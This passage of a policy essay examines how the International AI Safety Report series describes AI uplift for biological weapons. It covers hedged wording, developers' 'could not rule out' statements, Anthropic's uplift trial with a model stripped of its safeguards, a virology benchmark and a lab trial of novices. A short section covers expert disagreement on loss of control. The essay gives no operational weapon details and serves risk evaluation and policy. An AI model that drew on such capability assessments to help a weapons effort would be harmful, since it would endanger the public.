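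| January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | Uplift | OpenAI's tests of o1; models that predict or design molecules | Large-scale risks in near-future models (the writers) |
| October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | Uplift in the near future | A virology troubleshooting test; safeguards at three developers | Dangerous capabilities in newly released models (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
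| November 2025 | Developers "could not rule out" misuse of their models | Possible misuse, with no estimate of likelihood | The October update | Misuse of newly released models (all three developers) |

New evidence accounts for much of the shift between May 2024 and January 2025. The o1 results justified a firmer statement about what AI could do for experts planning laboratory work, but not as firm a statement about novices. New evidence also explains why the statements about what could not be ruled out moved from future threats to models that companies were releasing. As models scored higher on more demanding tests, it became harder to argue that they were too weak to help anyone.

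In the same period, however, the writers stopped giving it as their own judgment that large-scale risks were hard to rule out, as they had in May and January. From October they reported instead that the companies could not rule them out. This accurately describes what the companies had announced, but a minister cannot tell from it whether the writers found the companies' reasoning convincing.

Other changes were only in the phrasing. Nothing in the October update withdrew or weakened the o1 results, so the move from "lowering some barriers" to "could soon assist" has no obvious basis in the evidence. The merging of the three companies' findings in November has no obvious basis in the evidence either. The wording also varies within single documents, by about as much as it does between some editions. The January edition uses both "surpass" and "sometimes" for one test result, and the October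 update uses both "are uplifting" and "could soon assist". A changed verb from one edition to the next is therefore not a reliable sign that the scientists had changed their minds.

### What readers cannot infer without the drafts

The published texts do not show that the milder wording of October 2025 was a response to objections to the January claim. "Could soon assist" may have been in the first draft of the October text. The change may also reflect new writers' own choice of words, since only Daniel Privitera and Vasilios Mavroudis from the interim edition's writing group were still in the group for the first Key Update.

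The executive summary of January 2025 refers to OpenAI as "one AI company". OpenAI seems unlikely to have asked for this, because it is not on the list of companies that reviewed that edition, and the section on biological attacks names it. The writers may have preferred to keep company names out of the summary, or a reviewer may have suggested it.

Readers also cannot tell what effect the company reviewers had. Companies first reviewed the report for the January 2025 edition, and its wording on biology was more alarming than that of the interim edition. The o1 results arrived in the same period and could explain the change, so the companies may still have softened a more alarming draft. They may also have made the wording more alarming, if a company pointed out evidence that the writers had missed.

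The October phrase "limited and contested" raises a similar problem. The writers cited a published debate about whether AI would help realistic attackers, so at least some of the disagreement was in the wider field. Only their comments on the text would show whether they disagreed among themselves, and on which point. The drafts might also show whether the January summary once included the figure of 72 per cent and somebody replaced it with "sometimes", or never included it.

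## The biological section of the 2026 report, sentence by sentence

Section 2.1.4 of the February 2026 edition covers biological and chemical risks in about seven pages. Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that AI systems "now match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" of relevant knowledge, and that novices can find and interpret information faster with them than with internet searches alone. They are more cautious about how much danger this creates, and most of their hedges come where they move from test results to risk.

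This is reasonable because researchers have tested models' knowledge many times and seldom measured uplift. But a minister mainly wants to know about the risk, so she has to rely on the hedged sentences, some of which are much more informative than others.

### Five kinds of hedge

| Kind of hedge | Example from the section | What the writers commit themselves to |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusion statement | Developers "could not rule out the possibility" that new systems could assist novices | The companies reached this conclusion; the writers may or may not share it |
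| Unnamed attribution | "Some experts argue" that the remaining barriers still hinder novices | Somebody qualified holds this view, which may be common or rare, right or wrong |
| Declared uncertainty | "Substantial uncertainty remains" about how much AI increases the overall risk | Nobody knows the size of the effect |
| "Mixed" evidence | "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed" | Studies have had different results; the writers do not choose between them |
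| Call for larger studies | "larger studies are needed to confirm these results" | The results so far point in one direction but are not yet firm |

The call for larger studies is the most useful of these to a minister because it shows which way the evidence leans and what would settle the matter. The declared uncertainty is more useful than it looks in isolation, because the report attributes it to legal limits on research, classified data and results that are unsafe to publish. The report also notes that most tests examine a single AI tool, whereas a real project might use several, so it is unclear whether the tests "under- or overestimate risk". It does not state how wide the uncertainty is.

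The 2026 report describes its uncertainty about biological weapons risk in two ways. In the body of the section, the uncertainty is about "how much AI systems increase" the risk, which implies some increase. In the key points, it is about how AI capabilities "affect risk in practice", which leaves open whether they increase it at all.

Bengio and colleagues limit one finding precisely. They report that researchers used an AI model to design a significantly modified virus, and add that this virus infects bacteria rather than humans. By contrast, they use no hedge beyond the word "can" in one of the section's most alarming sentences, where they state that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. They support this claim with one reference and do not mention whether anyone tested the designs, although they warn elsewhere in the section that AI-generated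 designs often fail to work.

### Who "some experts" are

The 2026 report says "some experts" think the remaining practical barriers still hinder novices. It also uses "some experts" for the view that AI makes it "somewhat easier" to develop a weapon than internet access alone does. Readers have to follow the reference numbers to find out who these experts are.

For "somewhat easier", the writers cite a 2024 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that also reviewed the 2026 edition. One of the 2024 report's four authors, Richard Moulange, is in the 2026 writing group. For the view that barriers remain, the writers cite three works. The newest, a 2025 conference paper titled *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, has 13 authors, including Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who are also in the writing group.

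"Some experts" therefore include people who helped to write the report, although the phrase makes the views sound as if they came from outside. A minister might have given the views more attention if she had known that four of the report's writers had put their names to one or the other. The overlap is not improper, because a good writing team will include people who have published on the subject. It also does not prove that the writers disagreed, since a weapon could have become somewhat easier to make and still be very hard to make.

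The other two works cited for the remaining barriers date from 2014, long before chatbots could advise on laboratory problems. Judging by their titles, both are largely about expertise, and one is specifically about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues write in the same section that AI can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, so AI may have lowered part of the barrier since 2014.

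The 2026 report presents "somewhat easier" as a conclusion that "these capabilities" have led experts to reach, directly after describing a test result from 2025. But the source for that conclusion is a think tank report from 2024, which could not have been responding to that result, and the think tank may hold a stronger view now. The section also describes an "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise, but it cites only one paper, from 2020, before the first widely used chatbots.

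*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) makes a stronger claim than the report does. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Chemistry may be a poor guide to biology, so a cautious reader need not accept the argument. But Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper only for weaknesses in the safeguards. A minister who reads the section therefore learns that some experts think AI makes weapons "somewhat easier" to develop, but not that named researchers have made a stronger claim.

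### Three company statements in one sentence

The sentence about what developers could not rule out is the edition's most prominent finding on biology. In the body of the section, Bengio and colleagues attribute it to "several major AI developers" and cite documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They describe each case separately in a box, as they did in October 2025, so readers can compare the summary with the cases.

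In the box, only Anthropic said that it could not rule something out, in its statement on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" but treated GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" as a precaution. It uses that label for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning alert, which is a positive finding.

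The summary sentence keeps the point common to all three cases, that each company added safeguards without having proved that its model was dangerous. Like the merged sentence of November 2025, it omits the difference between an alert and an absence of proof. It also adds the word "novices", which does not appear in the box. The October 2025 update had used the word about OpenAI's models, but not about Google DeepMind's.

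Anthropic was more specific in a later description of the decision, writing that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help "people with basic STEM backgrounds" who tried to develop such weapons. "No longer" implies that the company had felt able to rule this out for its earlier models, and "confidently" indicates how much assurance it wanted. A person with a basic background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics might be an engineer or a chemistry student, whereas a minister who reads "novices" may picture any member of the public.

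Ho and Berg explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the company's stricter protections were designed for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model could fall short of this demanding threshold and still be of considerable use to someone planning an attack.

The degree of help therefore matters, and the 2026 edition describes it inconsistently. According to the key points of the biological section, developers could not exclude the possibility that their models would "meaningfully assist" novices. The body of the section, the executive summary and the introduction all omit "meaningfully", though the introduction keeps "confidently". Without "meaningfully", the statement is close to trivial, because even an encyclopedia can assist a novice to some degree.

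### The trial behind Anthropic's statement

Anthropic had specific evidence for its concern about its model. Bengio and colleagues report that in "a recently published real-world uplift study", AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial assistance with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. They do not say who ran the study. The only clues are the reference, which is to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, and the asterisk that the series puts beside company publications.

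The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes what appears to be this trial. Groups of eight to ten people, contracted through SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

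"Real-world" is therefore a generous description. The trial had real participants and a proper comparison with the internet, but the participants only wrote plans and did no laboratory work. They also used a model without the public version's safeguards, so the trial measured what the model could do for people who had got past those safeguards.

*Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the internet group scored 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic used the ratio of the two scores, which was 2.53, and had set 2.8 as the highest ratio it would accept without stricter protections. It judged 2.53 to be "sufficiently close" to that limit that it could not rule out the higher level of risk.

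If these figures are right, the trial detected a great deal of help, and Anthropic could not rule out that the help exceeded a limit. The phrase "could not rule out" conveys this poorly, because most readers would take it to mean that the tests had detected no help, or too little to be sure of. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said more directly that the model had performed at a "significantly greater" level in the trials than Google search and earlier models.

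The result should be read with caution because the groups were very small, which makes the ratio imprecise. At the extremes of the 13-point margins, it could be anywhere from about 1.3 to about 6.3, and the trial could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2.8. The ratio is also an awkward measure because it has an upper limit. If people with only the internet score 25 per cent, a perfect score is only four times as high. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the model's release, made this objection and quotes a reply, apparently from the company, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

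Other tests of the same model gave mixed results. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, specialists who examined it for dangerous abilities noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". But the model also made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Section 2.1.4 includes neither finding, although both would have fitted in the space taken by the sentence about novices and would have been more informative to a minister.

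The headline finding's tentative wording seems to have come from the companies. Under their safety policies, they assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which invites an answer in the form "we cannot rule it out". The 2026 report repeats that answer. It includes the stronger result from the trial only in the body of the section, two pages after that statement, and does not connect the two.

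Bengio and colleagues also rely heavily on one source, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4. They cite it in eight places in the section, including for the non-exclusion statement, the claim that novices find information faster, and the uplift study. A reader could easily mistake these for separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic, which ran the study, and Deloitte, which graded it, are both listed as reviewers of the edition, so each had a chance to comment on how the writers described the study.

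### "Mixed", "somewhat easier" and "substantially more"

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the size of AI's effect in three ways. A heading describes the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed". The report also says that some experts think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than it is with the internet alone. In a passage on what has changed since January 2025, it says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone".

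"Mixed" is the least accurate of these. The Anthropic trial found a substantial effect, while two 2024 studies of older models, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found little or no effect, and their results were generally not statistically significant. These findings do not conflict if AI systems improved in the meantime, since the effect would then be small in 2024 and larger in 2025. The report itself calls the earlier studies outdated, so "changing" might have been a better word.

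They also criticise the older studies for small samples and potentially unrepresentative participants. The newer trial was small too, with eight to ten people in each group, but the writers do not mention its size. Their later request for larger studies partly makes up for the omission.

"Somewhat easier" and "substantially more" can both be true, because the first describes how hard it is to develop a weapon and the second describes how much assistance a person receives. A novice might get a great deal of help with planning and still lack the equipment or skill to develop one.

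The same increase in risk can look large in relative terms and small in absolute terms. Suppose that a beginner has a 25 per cent chance of writing a workable plan with the internet and a 60 per cent chance with AI, and that either way only one workable plan in 1,000 leads to a weapon. The beginner's chance of success then rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 1,700, which is more than double but an increase of only 0.035 percentage points. Which description is more useful to a minister depends partly on how many people are likely to try, and the section contains no estimate of that.

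The two claims are consistent, but the 2026 report attributes them oddly. It presents the stronger claim, that AI gives substantially more help than the internet, as what the evidence suggests, subject to confirmation. It attributes the milder claim, that AI makes the task at least somewhat easier, to "some experts". Somebody who accepts the stronger claim would normally accept the milder one too, unless the help is useless in practice. If that was the doubt, the report could have said that AI helps people plan, but that nobody yet knows whether it helps them carry out the plan.

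The evidence for "substantially more" is also thinner than the plural "controlled studies" implies. The report describes only one trial with such a result, Anthropic's. It also cites benchmarks, including a virology test that compares models with experts, but that comparison alone cannot show how much more a beginner would gain from a model than from the internet.

### Beating 94 per cent of experts

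On that virology test, a model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting. This is the section's most striking number, and the October 2025 update had also reported it. Bengio and colleagues identify the model as OpenAI's o3. Nine researchers published the test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. Three of them, Jasper Götting, Dan Hendrycks and Seth Donoughe, informally reviewed the edition, so the writers probably had a chance to check that they had described the test correctly.

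The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another group of developers, covers a newer AI model and describes the test's design. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. They left out explicitly hazardous material. Of the full test's 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image and the other 107 use text alone.

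The 94 per cent figure is the share of experts whom the model beat, not the share of questions it answered correctly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, experts answered only 21.1 per cent of the text-only questions correctly, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get most of the answers wrong. The biological section omits o3's score and the number of experts it was compared with, both of which would help a minister judge the result.

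The result still matters because people usually learn troubleshooting from colleagues at the bench, and somebody working alone and in secret would have no colleagues to ask. If a model can supply that advice, there is one less reason to think published instructions are of little use to an outsider.

But nobody in the test acted on the model's advice. To do so, a beginner would have to notice that an experiment had failed, describe the problem accurately, and carry out the suggested remedy. She would also have to recognise bad advice, which an expert can do much better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in their key points, where they immediately follow the figure with a warning that its effect on risk is uncertain.

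### What disappears as the text gets shorter

Few ministers will read seven pages on biology. They are more likely to see the section's key points, the three-page executive summary, the page of key developments at the front of the edition, or the press release. The table compares these versions.

| Version | Figure of 94 per cent | Barriers to making a weapon | Uplift studies | Help that developers could not rule out |
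|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the section | Yes | "Some experts argue" that they are still significant | One substantial effect; little or none in older studies | "assist novices" |
| Section's key points | Yes | A fact, which makes the risk uncertain | Only that they are difficult to conduct | "meaningfully assist novices" |
| Executive summary | No | "difficult to assess" how far they still constrain people | Absent | "assist novices" |
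| Key developments | No | Absent | Absent | "meaningfully help novices" |
| Press release | No | Absent | Absent | "meaningfully help novices" |

Every version keeps the non-exclusion statement, but the executive summary omits the trial that found substantial help, the older studies that found little, and the only number, 94 per cent. There was evidently no objection to numbers in the summary, since its paragraph on cyberattacks says that an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a competition. Leaving out the 94 per cent may have been wise, because people could easily misunderstand it without an explanation.

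The report's treatment of the barriers is harder to defend. It attributes them to "some experts" in the body, presents them as fact in the key points, and in the executive summary calls it difficult to assess how much they still matter. These are three different positions, and the order in which they were reached is unknown. The key developments and the press release carried by PR Newswire omit the barriers. Somebody who reads only the press release learns that tests could not rule out help for novices, but not that a novice would also need equipment, materials and practical skill.

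The key points also omit the figures on specialised biological AI tools. In the body of the section, Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those, or about 14 per cent of all the highest-performing tools, were fully open source. Accessibility was part of the study's misuse rating, so it is not surprising that many of the highly rated tools were open. They also cite a survey of 375 tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The key points instead state that "most biological AI tools are open-weight", meaning that anyone can download them. That may well be true, but it is broader than either figure supports.

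Different readers took different messages from the edition. The key developments page refers to "heightened concerns about misuse", which describes what people fear, but Transformer's article on the launch said that AI's scientific advances had heightened the threat itself. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, found evidence of a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research over the year. *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, on the law blog Inside Privacy, was more careful and kept both the substantial uncertainty and the practical barriers. Because the wording leaves so much open, a minister's impression of the report depends a good deal on which adviser summarises it.

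### How the same writers describe loss of control

Twelve pages after the biological section begins, the same edition discusses loss of control, the possibility that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues are much more open about disagreement here. In the key points they write, "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe.

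The writers then explain that experts disagree because they have different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them. In the body of the section, the writers present the two camps' views in consecutive sentences, with references for each, so a reader can see what the dispute is about and whom to read on either side.

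On loss of control, the 2026 report says that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". The biological section never states whether current AI systems are capable enough to make a biological attack by a novice feasible, although the series had offered a view on the current threat in May 2024.

The biological section would have been clearer if it had followed the same pattern. It had the material to do so. Some experts emphasise the barriers that remain, while others emphasise how much help AI now gives. They differ partly over how much tacit knowledge matters and whether a written plan is a good guide to success in a laboratory. But the section presents the two views separately, without presenting either as a response to the other.

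The difference may be justified. Expert opinion may really be less divided about biology, since some researchers doubt that loss of control could ever happen, but nobody doubts that biological weapons are possible. The disagreement about loss of control is also mostly about future systems, while a firm statement about biology would concern products that companies are selling now, and the evidence for it may be secret or unsafe to publish. The biology specialists may also have found it easier to agree on the word "uncertain" than on a description of their differences. The published text is consistent with any of these explanations.

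The loss-of-control section gives no probability for the outcome and no count of the experts in each camp, so "varies greatly" might describe an even split or a large majority with a few dissenters. A minister can still learn from the phrase that informed people have examined the question and reached opposite conclusions, which "substantial uncertainty remains" does not convey.

### No probability of harm

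The numerical forecasts by Bengio and colleagues in this edition are about AI capabilities. The biological section, executive summary and introduction contain no estimate of how likely a biological attack is or how much AI changes that likelihood.

The 2026 report comes close to explaining why when it identifies the main gap in the evidence as the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk. Researchers have little good data on the attackers and defences that such estimates depend on, so a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

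Yet the same objection applies, though less strongly, to forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2030, which the report includes. An imprecise forecast can still be useful. The report could have given a range of expert estimates, as forecasters have done elsewhere. A very wide range would have shown a minister how little experts agree, and it would also have let her compare the risk with others that compete for the same money.

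The February wording appears to be the latest in the series. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November 2025 document as the second of two Key Updates since January 2025, and no further edition or update seems to have followed by late 2026. However, several of the results that were pending when the report was written have since come out. The report mentions that a new study of how much AI helps novices in practice, partly funded by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had not yet produced results.

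## The evidence dilemma and a laboratory trial that reported after the 2026 report

A minister who read the February 2026 edition could require safeguards at once or wait for an industry-funded study whose results were not yet published. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice the evidence dilemma. Fifteen days after their report, a trial came out that is almost certainly that study. It is the largest published trial of its kind, but its main result was too imprecise to settle the matter, and it tested models that were already being replaced.

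### How the reports state the dilemma

In January 2025, Bengio and his co-authors warned that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". But waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for example if AI abilities improved suddenly.

The 2026 edition changes both halves. Bengio and colleagues now write that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures or even lead to harmful ones, but they no longer mention unnecessary ones. They write that waiting can leave society "vulnerable", but no longer that it could make mitigation impossible. Overall, the new wording is slightly more critical of early action and slightly less critical of delay. It also contrasts acting "too early" with waiting for "conclusive" evidence. Nobody favours acting too early, and few people would insist on conclusive proof,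 so most of a minister's real options lie between the two.

David Collingridge described an earlier form of the evidence dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but its harms are not yet known. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore advised governments to prefer decisions they could later reverse at low cost.

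Collingridge worried about entrenched technology, while Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, worry about entrenched policy. Both can happen with AI and biology. A government may find it hard to repeal a licensing scheme once officials and companies have built their work around it, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### How much evidence, for which measure, and who must provide it

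The evidence dilemma does not specify how much evidence is enough for a minister to act. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first publication in the series, leaves this to policymakers, who "must also judge the appropriate level of prudence and caution", because of the rule against recommendations.

The evidence needed also depends on the measure and on how severe the harm could be. A minister needs less evidence to make companies report their test results than to ban a model, because the reporting rule costs less and is easier to drop if it proves pointless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. It still defers risks that would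 need AI capabilities not yet on the horizon.

Risk management frameworks also differ in where they place the burden of proof. According to Bengio, some trigger safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a tool for the second approach called a safety case, in which a developer presents convincing evidence that its system is safe.

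This choice determines what a non-exclusion statement means in practice. Suppose a company reports that it could not rule out that its model helps novices. If the government has to show danger, it has no grounds to act, because nobody has shown any. If the company has to show safety, it has failed to do so and must add safeguards or hold the model back. The statement's wording doesn't settle which rule applies, so the minister has to decide.

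Neither rule works well when experiments are small and rare. If governments must prove danger, a lack of studies protects the companies. Hardly any capable model could pass a rule that makes companies prove safety, because a small trial cannot show that a model gives no help. That rule would in effect require safeguards on every advanced model, which may be sensible but differs from judging each model on its results.

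### A dispute among the report's own contributors

Three of the 2026 edition's writers, Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor, and one of its Senior Advisers, Arvind Narayanan, have argued publicly about how much evidence governments should require.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that insists on strong evidence before acting may never get it. Developers choose what to disclose about their models, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Researchers also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before, and an AI-assisted biological attack is both.

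Their remedy treats two kinds of rule differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how developers do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Developers would give regulators full documents and the public a redacted version, which would suit biology, where some details are unsafe to publish.

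*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the 2025 version of the dilemma and takes a similar approach, examining transparency rules, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

A sceptic could reply that process rules postpone the hard decision, since a minister must still decide whether to allow the models while collecting better evidence. The rules would also burden developers, although Casper and colleagues point out that the largest have already promised to do much of what they propose. Their comparison with the tobacco industry, which called for more research to delay regulation, is less convincing for biological risk. Tobacco companies were disputing a large body of evidence, whereas biologists with no stake in AI have had few experiments to draw on.

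Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a different view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they write that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The argument for this standard is that a mistaken ban can do lasting damage, since a company may have lost its business, or a laboratory a useful tool, before anyone learns that the ban was unnecessary. Bommasani and his co-authors also want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it, which uplift trials try to measure.

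"High" is undefined, which is a problem because the only evidence of a rare catastrophe that would satisfy everybody might be the catastrophe itself. Casper and colleagues also complain that the article's four milestones are so vague that existing work arguably meets them, and that five of its authors did not disclose ties to industry. The disclosure complaint is fair, but it does not rebut the article's argument.

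The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would ask for more evidence before a ban than before a reporting rule. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not specify how regulators should bring these about. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence, and what should happen until governments have it.

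Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful that the risk can be estimated at all. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. The objection applies less to biological weapons, which people have made and used before, but there is no record of attacks that depended on AI. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand many kinds of shock, rather than rely entirely on a forecast or on restricting the technology.

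In biology, resilience could mean better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Bengio and colleagues list all three as ways to reduce the risk. These measures would also help in a natural outbreak, so a minister can justify them without knowing how much AI has added to the danger. They would still work if someone downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. But new drugs take years to develop, and even a well-prepared country might notice an attack only after many people were ill. Resilience also competes with other spending, so a minister still needs some idea of how large the risk is.

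All four contributors could accept the dilemma as the 2026 report states it, because the report describes the downsides of both choices without weighting either. That may help explain the wording, though the rule against recommendations may be enough to explain it.

### When waiting is cheaper

An example with invented numbers shows what the minister is missing. Suppose that safeguards impose a burden of 5 and that, if the danger is real, a year without them does harm of 40, measured in the same unit. The probability that the danger is real is *p*, and she can find out for certain whether it is by running a one-year study.

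Acting now costs 5 whether or not the danger is real. If she waits and the danger is real, she suffers harm costing 40 and then buys the safeguards for 5, a total of 45. If she waits and there is no danger, she pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs 45*p* on average, which is less than the cost of acting now only when *p* is below 5/45, or about 11 per cent.

Suppose she knows only that "substantial uncertainty remains" about *p*, which is equally true of a 5 per cent chance and a 20 per cent chance. The average loss from waiting is 2.25 at 5 per cent, so she should wait, but 9 at 20 per cent, so she should act. Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that a clear understanding of the risks will allow institutions to act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", but they give no likelihood for biological weapons.

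The 11 per cent depends on several assumptions. The safeguards stop all the harm, they cost the same now as later, and she pays for them once. The study is free and never wrong. She also cares only about average costs, and can measure deaths and money on a single scale. The threshold moves a long way when some of these assumptions change:

| Assumption | Waiting is cheaper when *p* is below |
|---|---|
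| Original example | 11% |
| A year of unprotected harm costs 400, not 40 | 1.2% |
| Safeguards prevent only half the harm | 20% |
| The measure also brings benefits worth 4 in natural outbreaks | 2.4% |

The last row shows the case for resilience. If the other benefits are worth 5 or more, they justify the measure on their own, whatever the value of *p*.

A minister deciding whether to act or wait is judging whether *p* is above some threshold, whether or not she writes that judgement down. The calculation can therefore be useful even if nobody knows the true figures, because a rough range from experts, such as 1 to 5 per cent or 10 to 40 per cent, might be enough to decide the matter.

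The assumption that the study will still be valid when it arrives fits AI worst. Suppose the study tests the models on sale today, but developers replace them before the results come out. Even if the study clears the old models, the minister may think there is a 20 per cent chance that the new ones are dangerous. At 20 per cent she should act, so she buys the safeguards after all. Waiting has then cost her 5 in every case, plus 40 if the danger was real, for an average of 5 + 40*p*. This is more than the cost of acting at once for any *p* above zero.

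She could instead keep waiting for a study that catches up. If the danger is real and persists, each year of waiting costs her another 40, so the expected cost over five years is 200*p*. A single payment of 5 at the start would be cheaper if *p* is above 2.5 per cent. But safeguards can become outdated. If she must pay 5 every year to keep them effective against new models, they are cheaper than going without only if *p* is above 12.5 per cent.

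An outdated study can still be useful. If last year's models clearly helped novices, this year's more capable ones probably do too, at least without safeguards. A finding that last year's models did not help is much weaker evidence about this year's models.

### The trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who work mostly at Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* on 18 February 2026. They recruited 153 novices with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, so they were not a representative sample of the general public.

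The participants worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical help from staff. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. These were two of the models that developers had released with extra safeguards because they could not show that the models were safe.

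This trial is almost certainly the unreported study that Bengio and colleagues mentioned, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had partly funded. The forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study of novices that the forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics. Hong and colleagues list both among their funders, and the design matches. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, but the 2026 edition covers only evidence published before December 2025, and the trial had not reported by then. Patricia Paskov, one of the edition's writers, contributed to the trial's design. Among the edition's informal reviewers, Luca Righetti is a senior author of the trial, Jasper Götting sat on its adjudication committee, and Seth Donoughe helped with design and operations.

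The trial's industry funding is a reason to look closely at its methods. The Frontier Model Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with design or operations. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. These conditions would have made it hard for a company to influence the outcome.

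The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Why this does not show that AI makes no difference

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, so chance could easily hide a real effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

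Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a difference that 153 people would have been enough to detect. With the low rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

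Suppose the minister in the earlier example believed before the trial that there was a 20 per cent chance that AI doubles a novice's odds, and that it otherwise makes no difference. Suppose also that the danger is real only if the odds double. The trial would find nothing significant 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 per cent of the time if it made no difference. After a null result, her estimate should fall to about 14 per cent, which is still above the 11 per cent at which acting becomes better than waiting. If she had instead given a 20 per cent chance to a tripling, which the trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting, her estimate should fall to about 7 per cent and she could wait.

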